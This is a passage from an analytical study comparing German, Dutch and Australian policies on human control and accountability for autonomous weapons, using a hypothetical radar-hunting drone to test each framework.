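Dahlmann (2023) told the Bundestag that a norm of human control matters because it makes decisions legally and ethically attributable to people. Limits set before launch can serve that purpose if somebody records who set them and why. The Bundestag's research service accepts that people can carry out some legal assessments in advance, but it sees legal and ethical problems with decisions that have to be made in the situation itself, particularly where the legal balancing is complex.

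### Does AI only support the decision?

In the same section, the BMVg describes AI as a tool that supports decisions, not as "an autonomous decision-maker", and says that people keep control over critical decisions. The Bundeswehr (2026) likewise says on its website that people will continue to make the important decisions and that AI will support them.

This is hard to reconcile with a weapon that fires without human interaction. When the captain's drone matches a signal at 06:10 and dives, it is carrying out an attack rather than advising a person. The two passages are consistent only if the launch counts as the decision and everything afterwards as its execution. The ministry appears to take this view. In September 2026 a spokeswoman repeated that the decision to use military force stays with people, and gave the example of a ship's defences that engage incoming missiles by themselves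 after a human has released them to do so.

That reading works for a defensive gun that a captain switches on when missiles are already in the air, because she knows what is coming and the gun only has to hit it. It becomes less convincing as the weapon operates for longer and over a larger area. If a drone searches a hundred square kilometres for two hours, its software determines which radar is destroyed, and perhaps whether any is. It is hard to call this mere support, even if the captain is rightly held responsible for it.

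The ministry's vocabulary is inconsistent. Its rules on record-keeping refer to logging "AI decisions", and another rule requires somebody to clearly name "a responsible person or system component" for each decision. Taken literally, this means software could be responsible for a decision to attack, which would contradict the rest of the concept. The rule appears in a section on tracing how a system produced its output, so it probably means only that investigators should be able to find the component that caused an error. The ministry should have used a word other than "responsible", because the document is partly meant to keep responsibility with people.

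Another passage allows for later changes to the policy. The ministry wants officials to consider how moral preferences change during crises and conflicts, and to reassess ethical principles continually, partly because an enemy may not share German values. It also expects that enemies may give fully autonomous systems the authority to decide and attack. International humanitarian law would still apply whatever the enemy did. But the preference for human interaction is a policy, not a law, so a German government at war could relax it.

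### The conditions shared with France

Section 3.3.5 of K-9000/102 gives the most practical account of control. The BMVg acknowledges that states do not share an understanding of how to put human control into practice. Germany and France want all members of the UN weapons convention to commit to certain measures. The BMVg lists nine things that people must do or be able to do for control to count as assured. The list is in no particular order, but its items can be sorted by the stage at which people do them.

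| Stage | What people must do |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Receive suitable training |
| Preparation | Understand how the weapon works, its effects and how its surroundings influence it |
| Preparation | Establish its reliability, safety and predictability through tests and certification, and secure it against unwanted access |
| Preparation | Carry out the Article 36 review |
| Preparation and mission | Be able to evaluate and monitor its reliability |
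| Preparation and mission | Be able to set and validate the rules for its use |
| Mission | Set a precise framework covering the objective, types of target, duration and area |
| Mission | Use it only within a responsible human chain of command |
| Mission and aftermath | Bear responsibility for the decision to use it, for its settings and for any violations of humanitarian law |

Most of the list concerns preparation, which other parts of the concept describe in more detail. Staff who were not directly involved in developing a system must validate it before use, with data that the developers did not use for training. High-risk systems must also pass what the ministry calls "zero-failure tests". Developers must set the tolerated margin of error in advance. A system then needs a conformity check and a permit for use. Lawyers conduct the weapons review separately.

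The requirement for a precise mission framework resembles the French ethics committee's framework of use, and it is the condition that most constrains a commander. A German officer could launch the drone with the captain's limits, but not without any limits. However, the ministry sets no maximum area or duration. A framework covering 5,000 square kilometres for three days would also be precise, so only the other conditions and the law of armed conflict could rule it out.

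None of the ministry's nine conditions requires a person to approve a strike or be able to stop one. The closest is the ability to monitor reliability, but a crew could watch a weapon fail without being able to intervene. A drone with no abort function could therefore meet all nine, though the ministry introduces them with "among other things", so it may have others in mind. The research service of the Bundestag, by contrast, includes effective means of intervention in the criteria for meaningful control.

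The list is also evidence of French policy, because the German ministry attributes to both governments much the same approach that the French MP Constance Le Grip described. A German document is not binding on French officers, but it makes her account more credible.

Responsibility is an odd item in this list. The other conditions describe work that gives people control, whereas responsibility is usually a reason for demanding control or a consequence of having it. A ministry could declare a colonel responsible for a weapon he does not understand without improving his control over it. The condition makes more sense as a rule that the Bundeswehr may not blame a weapon's software if its use violates humanitarian law.

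It is less clear which person is responsible. If the drone strikes a civilian weather radar and kills two technicians, the captain is presumably responsible for launching it and setting its limits, because the list ties responsibility to the decision to use the weapon and to its settings. The ministry also wants to avoid gaps in responsibility when contractors make design choices, and it requires validation of what it buys against NATO's ethical principles. But it names no single official as responsible for a weapon. It has created two chief AI officer posts, one for the whole ministry and one for the Bundeswehr. Both mainly coordinate and advise, and existing responsibilities have not changed.

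An inquiry would have some records to work from. Safety-critical systems must log every decision path, and each version of the software needs its own reference so that investigators can reconstruct it. But a drone that explodes on its target destroys the most important part of the record unless it transmits its log before impact, which the captain's drone cannot do because it has no radio link. Investigators could still examine the stored profile and rerun the software. The public would probably see little of this, because the ministry limits access to those who need to know.

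### What the government told parliament

Nine days before the concept took effect, the defence ministry replied to the Bundestag on behalf of the federal government (Bundesregierung). It answered 18 questions from the far-right AfD about military AI, drones and loitering munitions. The Bundestag published the answers on 1 April as Drucksache (printed paper) 21/5169, *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (Bundesregierung, 2026).

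One question concerned an apparent contradiction. How could Germany argue for bans in Geneva while helping NATO to develop technical standards for the same weapons? The government replied by distinguishing three classes:

- weapons with automated functions
- weapons with autonomous functions under human control
- fully autonomous weapons beyond human control

Germany rejects fully autonomous weapons and supports an international ban on them. It wants international rules for weapons with autonomous functions. On this account, its support for a ban does not contradict NATO's standards, because those standards concern weapons that Germany does not want to ban.

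The government's answer to parliament gives no examples, but it describes fully autonomous weapons as removed from human *Verfügungsgewalt*, roughly the power to decide what is done with something. Unlike the ministry's definition of LAWS in footnote 11, this description does not require that the weapon target persons or be able to learn. A machine that hunted ships wholly beyond human control would belong to the class that Germany wants to ban, but it would not be a LAWS under the ministry's definition. The answer to parliament is therefore the better guide to what Germany rejects.

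Its wording is also a problem, because in everyday language the captain's drone is beyond anyone's control once it has left. The government would presumably still count it as a weapon under human control, because people set its limits. The classification therefore depends on the same idea that the ministry wrote into K-9000/102 a few days later, that control can end at launch if it was good enough by then.

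The AfD also asked who is responsible under international law if an autonomous system attacks civilian targets because of a software error, whether the law is clear on this, and who is liable. The German government answered that a legal assessment is possible only in a specific case. It referred back to an assurance that the Bundeswehr always uses AI in compliance with the law and its rules of engagement.

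This caution is justified for criminal liability, which depends on what particular people knew. But the government could have confirmed the general rule of state responsibility without knowing the facts of any case. It could also have stated the principle, which the ministry was about to publish internally, that people bear responsibility for violations committed with such weapons. The assurance of lawful use does not answer the question, which was what happens when something goes wrong.

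Other replies were similarly brief. The government said it did not see a danger that human control would make defences against drone swarms less effective, and again referred to the law. When asked how it prevents German drone software from being used in fully autonomous warfare abroad, it said it decides on sensitive exports case by case, considering the intended use. The German reply contains no equivalent to the French ethics committee's recommendation to refuse all exports of LAWS.

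The government described one form of parliamentary control, the specific mandate that the Bundeswehr needs from the Bundestag for each armed operation. The mandate sets the operation's framework, and members could in principle use it to forbid certain autonomous weapons on a particular mission. The AfD had asked whether parliament would decide on the rules of engagement in detail, but the government did not promise that.

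### A retreat from the human in the loop?

The main criticism of K-9000/102 came from the investigative newsroom Correctiv. In *Autonome Waffen*, Eckert (2026) argued that the ministry now understands human control more broadly than before. He compared the concept with the government's 2020 answer to the Left party. Under that answer, a human had to decide on, control and be accountable for a weapon's use "as such with its limits and conditions", and the decision to use lethal force, and the responsibility for it, had to remain with a human. Under the new concept, Eckert wrote, a weapon can act by itself as long as a person takes part somewhere in the chain.

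Eckert put the point to the ministry, which gave two examples of attacks that might need no further human interaction. One was the ship whose defences engage missiles, drones or attack boats after a human release. The other was suppressive fire against enemy positions to rescue isolated soldiers. The spokeswoman gave no general answer when asked which steps, from finding a target to attacking it, a human must always take. Eckert also reported that German diplomats in Geneva had argued that permanent, direct human control was not needed.

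Axel Fersen raised a more basic objection after the UN talks in September. In *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen* (2026), he accused Germany of keeping the door open to lethal autonomous weapons. He argues that humans alone should control the whole chain of military force. That position would also rule out the automatic defences that ships already carry.

There are good reasons to doubt that the concept is a retreat. Germany had no published military policy that required a human in the loop, so the ministry did not repeal one. The 2020 answer is also less strict than it sounds. It does not mention each shot, so a commander who launches a drone within set limits has decided on its use "with its limits and conditions". The 2025 UN submission had already described control as boundaries for an algorithm. Sauer, who wanted a clear German position, wrote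 for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung that decisions over life and death should *as far as possible* not pass to machines, which also allows exceptions.

Others were pressing the ministry to move faster. In March 2026 the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Mehr KI für Verteidigung und Resilienz* warned of serious gaps on the digital battlefield and called for clear responsibilities and a basic trust in Germany's own AI, so that the Bundeswehr would not be paralysed when it had to decide or innovate. A default of human interaction "whenever possible" is cautious by comparison.

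Still, Eckert is right that something changed. A citizen who heard for years that humans would decide on lethal force could reasonably have pictured a person approving each attack. The ministry has now rejected such approval as a general rule. To its credit, it said so openly, and its list of nine conditions gives critics more to hold it to than the coalition agreements did. But it has not set a new minimum, such as a decision that commanders may never leave to software. The legal scholar Christian Marxsen also considers the concept of human control in the international debate too vague. In *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg* (2026), he urged Germany to press hard for international regulation, because states had agreed neither a ban on fully autonomous weapons nor a convention on AI in weapons.

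The rescue example shows why a minimum matters. Suppressive fire is meant to keep enemy soldiers under cover so that others can move. In this example, it would fall on land, near the troops waiting for rescue. If an officer has marked a trench on the map and the weapon keeps firing at it, she has chosen the target, and the weapon is little different from a machine gun on a fixed mount. If the weapon looks for positions by itself, it has to distinguish an enemy trench from a cellar full of civilians, and enemy soldiers from the troops awaiting rescue. Someone in the trench may also try to surrender. The ministry's answer covers both versions of the weapon, but neither the answer nor K-9000/102 specifies who would order it to stop.

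## The Netherlands: meaningful human control

Dutch policy takes its definition of an autonomous weapon from *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), a joint report by two committees that advise the Dutch government. The Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) deals with foreign and defence policy, and the Advisory Committee on Issues of Public International Law (CAVV) deals with legal questions. They call a weapon autonomous if it selects and attacks targets by itself, the targets match criteria set beforehand, and a person decided to deploy it knowing that nobody could stop an attack once it was launched.

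The captain's radar-hunting drone meets this definition. So does the Israeli Harpy, a real drone of the same kind, which the committees named as one of the few such weapons already in use. Goalkeeper, the automatic gun on Dutch frigates, and Patriot, an air-defence missile system, do not meet it because their crews can intervene, though perhaps not before a first mistaken shot. The definition is therefore narrower than the Red Cross's. If engineers gave the captain's drone a radio link and an abort button, it would no longer be an autonomous weapon under the Dutch definition, even though it would still choose which radars to attack in the same way.

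The law already prohibits weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, that cause unnecessary suffering or whose effects nobody can control. The committees saw no reason to assume that autonomous weapons fall into any of these categories by definition. They expected such weapons generally to comply with the law when used on the high seas, under water or in sparsely populated areas, but thought compliance would be much harder where armies fight among civilians.

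The committees put "fully autonomous" weapons in a separate class. Such a weapon would act on rules it had learned or made for itself, and would run the whole process from forming a military objective to choosing the time and place of attack. The committees thought it unlikely that anyone would build one within the next few decades, and could not see why a state would want to.

### One attack through the wider loop

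The committees distinguished two loops. In the narrow loop, the weapon selects and attacks a particular target. The wider loop is the whole targeting process, in which people set objectives, choose the type of target, pick a weapon and plan its use. With an autonomous weapon, people are outside the narrow loop but still exercise control in the wider one.

NATO divides the targeting process into six steps. The captain's strike might go through them like this:

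1. A general sets the objective, which is that aircraft must be able to cross the area safely from 07:00.
2. Intelligence officers identify the type of radar that threatens the aircraft. Its crews keep moving it, so nobody can supply coordinates. The officers also check which civilian transmitters in the area use similar signals.
3. Planners compare weapons. A pilot could break off an attack at the last moment but would have to fly within range of the enemy's missiles. The drone cannot break off, but it puts no pilot at risk.
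4. A colonel reviews the test results and the legal advice, approves the drone and assigns the mission to the captain's unit.
5. The captain sets the ten-kilometre square and the two-hour limit, checks the target profile and orders the launch at 05:30. The drone hits a radar at 06:11.
6. Another aircraft photographs the wreckage, because the drone had no radio link to report what it hit. Officers compare the result with the order.

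The committees argued that the real decision to use force has moved earlier, to when the colonel and the captain commit the weapon. In their view, the drone decides nothing at 06:10 because it is applying people's rules to a signal from its sensor.

Suppose that at 05:50 a group of refugees stops to rest beside the radar. Nobody in the wider loop can now protect them. The committees would ask what the captain knew at 05:30. If refugees were moving through the area, she could not have been sufficiently certain that the attack would be lawful, and she should not have launched.

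Almost every weapon has a human somewhere in its wider loop, so that alone is little evidence of meaningful human control. The committees therefore adopted three components of such control from a working paper by the Center for a New American Security. People must decide consciously, they must know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to judge whether an attack would be lawful, and the weapon must have been designed and tested for realistic conditions, with properly trained people to use it. A captain who copied the search area from last week's order without looking at the map would be in the wider loop but would not have meaningful control.

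The government accepted nearly all of this. In *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie*, Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert (2016) endorsed the definition, the wider loop and the committees' view that meaningful human control needed no new law. They rejected fully autonomous weapons in advance, arguing that a state could not use them lawfully, but they also rejected a moratorium on developing them. Much of the technology is civilian, which raised the question of what a moratorium would cover, and only five of the 121 states in the UN weapons convention had supported one.

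The Dutch peace organisation PAX objected on moral grounds, arguing that people should not leave a decision over life and death to a machine, even if such weapons could one day comply with the law. The committees answered that under meaningful human control a person has intended the use of lethal force, even if software picks the individual target. That answer is persuasive when the target is a radar site, but less so for a weapon aimed at people, where the captain would have intended the death of some soldier in the area but not of the particular man the weapon found.

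### What the second report changed

In July 2021 the Dutch government told parliament that fully autonomous weapons are those not under meaningful human control. This definition is much broader than the 2015 description of them as machines that set their own objectives. It could include quite a simple weapon if its users did not understand it.

In December 2021, the AIV and CAVV published their second report, *Autonomous weapon systems*. They urged the government to pursue an explicit ban on fully autonomous weapons, mainly because states and armed groups had greatly expanded their work on AI weapons since 2015. They also wanted international rules for other autonomous weapons, which they called "semi-autonomous". The ban and the rules could both go into a new protocol to the UN weapons convention. The committees saw this as spelling out existing law rather than creating new law, but it was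 still a change from 2015, when they had thought an interpretative guide would be enough.

They kept the 2015 definition of an autonomous weapon but dropped the phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop", which had not helped the international talks. They instead adopted a scale of autonomy developed by the roboticist Noel Sharkey and two Italian scholars, Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini.

| Level | Who does what |
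|---|---|
| I | A person selects the target and starts the attack |
| II | The weapon suggests targets and a person chooses |
| III | The weapon selects targets and a person must approve them |
| IV | The weapon selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can abort |
| V | The weapon selects and attacks according to goals set at planning or activation, with no further human involvement |

The committees describe level V as fully autonomous and therefore unlawful. The captain's drone and the Harpy are both plainly at level V. Yet a few pages earlier the committees list the Harpy as a semi-autonomous weapon, a category they borrowed from the French ethics committee's PALWS. Elsewhere they describe fully autonomous weapons as ones that learn their own rules, which neither drone does.

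An official who took the scale literally would ban the captain's drone, while one who followed the examples would allow it. The committees probably meant something closer to the second reading, because they say that the more autonomous a weapon is, the earlier people should exercise control. That advice would be pointless if control before launch could never be enough. But the committees should have divided level V into weapons with tight human limits and weapons without them.

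The semi-autonomous category is therefore very wide. It also includes the MQ-9 Reaper, a large drone that a crew flies by remote control, so you can tell little from the label about how much a person decides.

The committees' list of possible criteria for regulation is more useful. It covers the type of target, the duration, the area, the circumstances and how well people and machines work together. Far-reaching autonomy may be acceptable against incoming missiles but is harder to justify against people. Such autonomy is acceptable only for a limited time and in a limited area, because conditions change and civilians may arrive. A weapon should switch itself off if it malfunctions, stays out longer than planned or leaves its area. Operators should be able to watch it remotely and intervene, especially when it may kill. The captain's drone meets the time and area criteria but not the one on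 remote monitoring.

Unlike the Red Cross, the committees would allow semi-autonomous weapons to attack enemy fighters under meaningful human control, because they believe the risk to civilians is minimal in some situations. Outside armed conflict, where human rights law sets stricter limits on killing, they say lethal force must always remain under human control.

Before most missions abroad, the government sends members of parliament an "Article 100 letter" about the deployment. The committees also suggested that the government include more detail in these letters about any autonomous weapons the forces might use and the limits on them, such as whether a weapon may operate only at sea or only in defence. Members would then have specific details to question before a mission begins.

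### What the government accepted in 2022

Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022), the foreign and defence ministers, answered the second report in a letter to the House of Representatives on 17 June 2022. They described it as the new basis for Dutch policy. Its main answers were these:

| Advice of 2021 | Answer of 2022 |
|---|---|
| Pursue a ban on fully autonomous weapons | Accepted in full |
| Base regulation of other autonomous weapons on meaningful human control | Accepted, but without a specific definition |
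| Press states to write weapons reviews into national law and publish the results | Accepted in part; no compulsory full publication |
| Make explainable AI the basis for buying and using weapons | Accepted |
| Give the Dutch weapons-review committee a coordinating role with companies and researchers | Refused, as a distraction from its legal work |
| Consider strict state liability | To be explored |

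Supporting a ban was a change of position. The ministers acknowledged that the Netherlands had long been among the states that wanted existing law clarified but would not yet support a ban. However, they did not settle which weapons the ban would cover. A broad definition might include Goalkeeper and Patriot, which they considered vital to national security, and a very narrow one might have no practical effect. They also wanted Dutch forces to be able to research fully autonomous weapons with allies, so that they would know what an enemy might use.

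They came closest to setting a boundary when they said that states should explicitly prohibit weapons that cannot be used in accordance with international law. Using such a weapon is already unlawful, so the ban would mainly make the rule more visible and easier to invoke. It would probably not cover the captain's drone, which can be used lawfully in open country.

The ministers declined to define meaningful human control because the control a weapon needs depends on the situation. Stopping a missile over the open sea requires less control than fighting in a crowded city. They did call the committees' five criteria a good basis for regulation. *Filling the Empty Box*, a paper published by the European Society of International Law, had already called the requirement "little more than an empty box" so long as nobody had settled what makes control meaningful. The ministers' answer does not settle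 that question, but the criteria at least show what a definition would include. For example, an officer must be able to say where a weapon will search and for how long.

### From control to judgement

The letter also changed the emphasis of Dutch policy. The ministers wrote that the main objective of the ban was "to preserve human judgment in the deployment of autonomous weapon systems". People need control to exercise that judgement and comply with the law.

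In 2015 the committees had considered "judgement" as an alternative term and preferred "control". They argued that meaningful control always includes judgement, but that a person can exercise judgement without having control. For example, a commander may sensibly judge that a drone suits a mission but be unable to confine it to one valley. The ministers put "judgement" first, although their advisers had considered it the weaker term.

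The ministers wrote that meaningful human control remained the starting point for Dutch work within NATO, so their wording should not be read as a retreat from control. They also quoted the 2021 report, which had already linked meaningful human control to the role of judgement in deploying weapons. Still, a promise to preserve judgement is easier to keep than a promise to preserve control, because the captain exercises judgement when she launches a weapon, even if she cannot control it afterwards.

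In 2024, the Kingdom of the Netherlands' *Submission in accordance with resolution 78/241*, which set out Dutch views for the UN, described the 2022 letter as the basis of the government's policy. That autumn, the Kingdom's *UNGA 1C* statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee referred to considering "the appropriate level of regulation" for lethal autonomous weapons.

For military AI as a whole, the Netherlands now favours the word "responsible". The Kingdom of the Netherlands' *National contribution to SG report* (2025) commits the country to responsible development, deployment and use. A few months later, the country's *UNGA 1C80* statement called for AI to be designed and used responsibly throughout its life cycle and in accordance with international law. "Responsible" suits a subject that includes logistics and intelligence software, and the Netherlands had also used it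 in the name of the REAIM summits it started in 2023. But the word sets no requirement for when a person must decide, so it cannot replace the commitments on weapons in the 2022 letter.

The Netherlands also had a diplomatic reason not to press its own formula. In *GGE LAWS Briefing UN Disarmament Commission*, its disarmament ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, spoke as chair of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons. According to a government answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the country chaired the group from 2024 to 2026 and sought consensus on the elements of future agreements. A chair must find wording every delegation can accept, so the group's texts are poor evidence of what the Dutch government wants.

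At home, according to the same answer, the defence ministry was still investigating how to verify and validate military AI. Another paper published by the Tweede Kamer reported research into human control and liability for such systems. In a debate in the 2025–2026 session, the Christian Democrats (CDA) told the Tweede Kamer that AI must never fully replace human judgement, especially in matters of life and death. They also asked how the ministry monitors its use of AI and tests it against humanitarian law. The ministry's digital strategy focuses on greater combat power and includes investment in AI and autonomous systems.

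### The commander, the others and the state

In 2015 two Dutch advisory bodies, the AIV and the CAVV, rejected the claim that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap. They argued that accountability moves to an earlier point and rests mainly with the commander who decides to use the weapon and the soldier who activates it. In the radar strike, these people are the colonel, the captain and whoever carried out her order to launch.

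Under Dutch criminal law, a commander can be liable for a war crime if she knowingly accepts a substantial risk that her action will lead to one. The committees gave two examples: using a weapon in situations it was not developed for, and letting poorly trained operators use it. If the captain had seen test results in which the software repeatedly confused weather radars with military ones, and launched near a weather station anyway, a prosecutor would have a case.

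The International Criminal Court may be less able to act, because its statute requires intent and knowledge, which most scholars think excludes recklessness. The committees accepted that this would leave a gap at the Court, but pointed out that national law covers recklessness. Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert agreed that there was no accountability gap as long as people exercise meaningful control in the wider loop.

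By 2021 the committees were less confident and thought it "quite possible" that nobody would be legally liable for the harm, because each person had properly performed their assigned task. They considered it morally indefensible to prosecute the operator if the captain's drone had passed every test and then failed in a way nobody could have foreseen. A developer who had knowingly taken risks might be liable, but this would be hard to prove because developers work so far from the battlefield and so many other people test and use the weapon after them.

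Military law covers some cases that criminal law does not. The committees wrote that commanders remain responsible for everything that happens on the battlefield, even when a machine behaves unexpectedly, and that the government can impose disciplinary or administrative sanctions. The defence minister also shares responsibility. After a committee of officers and officials has carried out the Article 36 review, the minister decides whether the forces may use a new weapon.

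The state is responsible for unlawful attacks, and it also has a duty of care to buy from reliable producers, test what it buys and train the people who use it. It can breach that duty before anyone is hurt. As a precedent, the 2015 report cited a claims commission that held Eritrea responsible for bombing an airport because it had used "utterly inexperienced" pilots.

In 2021 the committees suggested going further, with strict liability for technical defects and design flaws. The state would pay for the damage even if it had been careful and had broken no rule, as it already must for some activities in space. Strict liability would not apply to a lawful strike on a military target. If the captain's drone killed two technicians because of an undetected fault, the victims' side would not have to prove negligence. States also have more money than individuals, and a defence ministry that expected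 to pay would have good reason to demand better testing.

Such a rule is the best proposal in the Dutch documents for cases in which everyone did their job and people still died, but it would need a new treaty. Hoekstra and Ollongren noted that it was not part of current international law and promised only to explore the options. The Netherlands also helped to pay for a study of responsibility by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

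### Long missions

The control a commander exercises before launch weakens the longer a weapon operates. Suppose the captain had a drone that could spend thirty-six hours searching for targets. Her map of civilian movements might be reliable on the first morning, but by the second evening an evacuation could have filled the roads, and she would have no way to call the drone back.

Critics had raised this problem before the first report. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics and other experts, wanted commanders to be able to notice changes in the target area and abort an attack quickly. The campaign group Article 36 wanted human control over each individual attack.

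ICRAC later published a paper by the two Italian scholars whose scale the Dutch committees used. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) wrote that human control must act as a fail-safe that prevents breaches of humanitarian law, make accountability possible, and ensure that a moral agent takes the decisions that affect people's lives. Control before launch supports accountability fairly well, since investigators can find the order and the officer who gave it. It also does much to ensure that a moral agent takes the decisions. But it is a poor fail-safe, because nobody can reach the drone if the plan turns out to be wrong after launch.

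The Dutch committees accepted much of this, writing in 2015 that human control is harder to exercise over a weapon that travels through changing surroundings for a long time. They replied that the gap between activation and attack requires commanders to show more restraint, and that a commander cannot later cite the gap to claim that the outcome was unforeseeable. If the captain cannot predict what the roads will look like on the second evening, she must set a shorter limit or use another weapon.

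This is a good reply where the surroundings are stable. The judgement behind using a weapon that attacks only warships in a closed-off stretch of sea might still be sound after thirty-six hours, but on a road near a city it could be out of date within an hour. A sensible time limit would depend on how quickly civilians can arrive. That varies from place to place, which is a reason not to write a single number into policy.

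Commanders under pressure tend to want longer missions, however, and the Dutch texts set no maximum length. The 2021 criteria offer better protection because they include remote monitoring, the means to intervene and automatic shutdown when a mission overruns. With these, the captain could recall the drone when the evacuation began. But the captain could not do so if an enemy jammed the radio link, and the committees did not specify whether a weapon that loses its link should shut down or keep searching.

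## Australia: a named officer accountable at every stage

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025), published in March 2026, requires an identifiable person to be accountable for every AI system from the first research until it leaves service. Dutch policy focuses on how much control a commander has over a weapon, while the Australian settings focus mainly on which officials accepted a system's risks, who recorded them and who was told about them next. Only one paragraph of the eleven-page document deals specifically with weapons.

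The settings apply to the department, the armed forces and the agency that manages Australia's nuclear-powered submarine programme. The signals intelligence service has its own rules. The settings also cover decision-support systems, logistics software and the most advanced general-purpose models. Personnel must follow the settings, but the department can change them without asking parliament and expects to do so as the technology develops.

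These rules apply only to systems that use AI, whether or not those systems choose targets. The department uses the OECD's definition, under which an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as decisions. A drone whose software learned from examples to recognise radars clearly meets this definition. A drone that compares each signal with a stored pattern, using a rule an engineer wrote by hand, may not, and a simple naval mine does not. On that reading, an office chatbot would have an Accountable Officer while some weapons that find their own targets would not, although the law of armed conflict and Article 36 review would still apply to those weapons.

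### The Accountable Officer

The Accountable Officer is the official who answers for a capability "in its present state in the technology life cycle". The department's examples are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities. A capability manager is usually very senior, such as the Chief of Army, and has to keep equipment and trained crews ready. A sponsor looks after the need a project is meant to meet, and a design authority approves the technical design. The settings use the word "official", so the officer could be a civilian. None of the examples is a field commander, so the captain who launches a drone would probably not be its Accountable Officer.

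Other Australian government agencies have a weaker version of the role. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountable officials* does not make these officials automatically responsible for their agency's use of AI, and it allows an agency to split the role between several people. The defence version assigns one person to one capability. The department must be able to identify that person, but it does not promise to name them publicly.

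When a system moves from one stage to the next, for example from acquisition into service, the role passes to a new officer, and the department requires a written record of the transfer. Before the transfer, the outgoing officer must document and accept the system's risks, limitations and controls, and explain them to the successor.

Unlike a transfer, delegation does not change who the Accountable Officer is. If a general is the Accountable Officer for a drone and lets a colonel approve its software updates, the colonel answers for approving a faulty one, but the general is still accountable for the drone. Transfers and delegations both have to be in writing.

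The department also rules out passing accountability to a technology, but it presents this as a principle and gives little argument for it. Penny Wong, Australia's foreign minister, came closer to an argument in her *Statement to the UN Security Council Open Debate* (2025). She said that human judgement, conscience and leaders who bear responsibility had so far restrained nuclear war, and that AI has no conscience and cannot be held accountable.

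Glen Schafer, who used to run an Australian defence research centre on autonomous systems, argues instead in Sian Powell's *Australia invests billions in AI ‘killer drones’ while resisting global ban* that a weapon can be accountable if it keeps an unbroken record of every data point and decision. Such a record would help an inquiry a great deal by explaining a strike. But somebody still has to answer for what it shows, because only a person can apologise, lose their job or decide to withdraw the weapon.

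### One drone, three officers

Suppose Australia develops its own radar-hunting drone, with software trained on thousands of recorded signals to recognise one type of enemy radar. The software gives each new signal a score between 0 and 1 for how closely it resembles the target. A civilian engineer, who is the design authority and the first Accountable Officer, has to set the minimum score for an attack. In trials, the drone misses a third of the enemy radars when the minimum is 0.95. She chooses 0.80, at which the drone finds nearly all of them but twice mistakes an old type of weather radar for a target.

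When the department acquires the drone, a brigadier becomes the second Accountable Officer. He reads the engineer's file, accepts the risk and adds a rule that nobody may use the drone within thirty kilometres of a weather station. Two years later the drone enters service, and a general becomes the third Accountable Officer. During a war, a captain launches one. The drone picks up a weather radar, gives its signal a score of 0.83, dives and kills two technicians.

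The general answers for the strike as Accountable Officer because the drone was in service when it happened. All officials remain accountable for their own decisions and contributions, so the captain still answers for the launch, the brigadier for accepting the value of 0.80, and the engineer for choosing it, even though she had handed over the file.

Each person's share of the responsibility depends on what the file contains. If the engineer recorded the two mistakes and the brigadier wrote his rule, but the general's staff left the rule out of the operating manual, most of the fault lies with the general's staff. If the engineer kept the mistakes out of the file, the general accepted a risk nobody had told him about, and an inquiry would focus on the engineer. The written transfers are the most useful part of the settings for an investigator because they show what each officer knew on taking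 over.

The case is harder if everyone did their job. Perhaps the weather station had installed a new transmitter that no database listed and no trial could have included. The settings make an official accountable for the "outcomes" of AI as well as the decisions, so the general would have to answer for two deaths he could not have prevented. The department does not define accountability or attach a penalty to it, so he might only have to explain what happened. It also does not address officials who have since retired. If the engineer had worked for the manufacturer, she would not have been a defence official, and the department would have to hold whoever accepted her design accountable instead.

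Machine learning makes the inquiry harder still. In *Artificial intelligence in the defence context*, John Harvey, a retired air marshal with a doctorate in computer science, points out that a weapon in the field may follow fixed rules that came from a training process rather than from an engineer. Officials might be able to trace each output without understanding where the rule behind it came from. In the example, the general could see that the drone attacked because the score was above 0.80, but he might never find out why training had led the software to score a weather radar at 0.83. Harvey thinks this complicates putting the Accountable Officer requirement into practice.

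None of this settles criminal liability, which an internal policy cannot create. The Australian Human Rights Commission told a parliamentary inquiry in 2024 that nobody knew who would be liable if an autonomous weapon broke humanitarian law, and warned of a "responsibility vacuum". Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, agreed that no individual might have the intent a crime requires, but said the state would then be responsible because it had decided to use the system. The inquiry agreed with him in the Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues*.

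That answer is right, but it does not cover the case for which the Dutch advisers suggested strict liability, where people die although the state has broken no rule. The Australian settings usefully make an official accountable within the department, but they give the victims no claim.

### Choosing a control model

The Accountable Officer also has to make sure that each system has an appropriate "control model". This is a description of how a user and the AI interact, how people exercise control while the system operates, and how it works with other machines. The department's examples include:

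- direct human oversight and supervision, which it equates with a human in or on the loop
- human-machine teaming
- machine-machine teaming

The officer must also see that users have training to match the risk.

Two Australian programmes suggest how much the models could differ. The Ghost Bat is an uncrewed jet that flies alongside crewed aircraft. Air Vice-Marshal Nicholas Hogan told parliament in November 2025 that the air force would call it semi-autonomous and that "we always have a person in control of it", either on the ground or in another aircraft (Parliament of Australia, *Uncrewed/Autonomous Systems and their integration into the Joint Force*). The Ghost Shark is a long-range uncrewed submarine that can strike targets. Radio waves hardly penetrate seawater, so a person could not supervise it continuously in the same way. Its Accountable Officer would need a model that relies more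 on limits set before it leaves.

Deane-Peter Baker, a professor of ethics at the University of New South Wales, doubts that keeping a human in the loop is the answer. He told Sian Powell that this arrangement requires a reliable communications link, and that anyone with one might as well use a remotely piloted weapon. This goes a little too far, since one operator with a link could supervise a dozen autonomous drones but could not fly them all. His stronger point is that nobody really knows whether a human in the loop improves the results, because operators tend to favour what the machine suggests.

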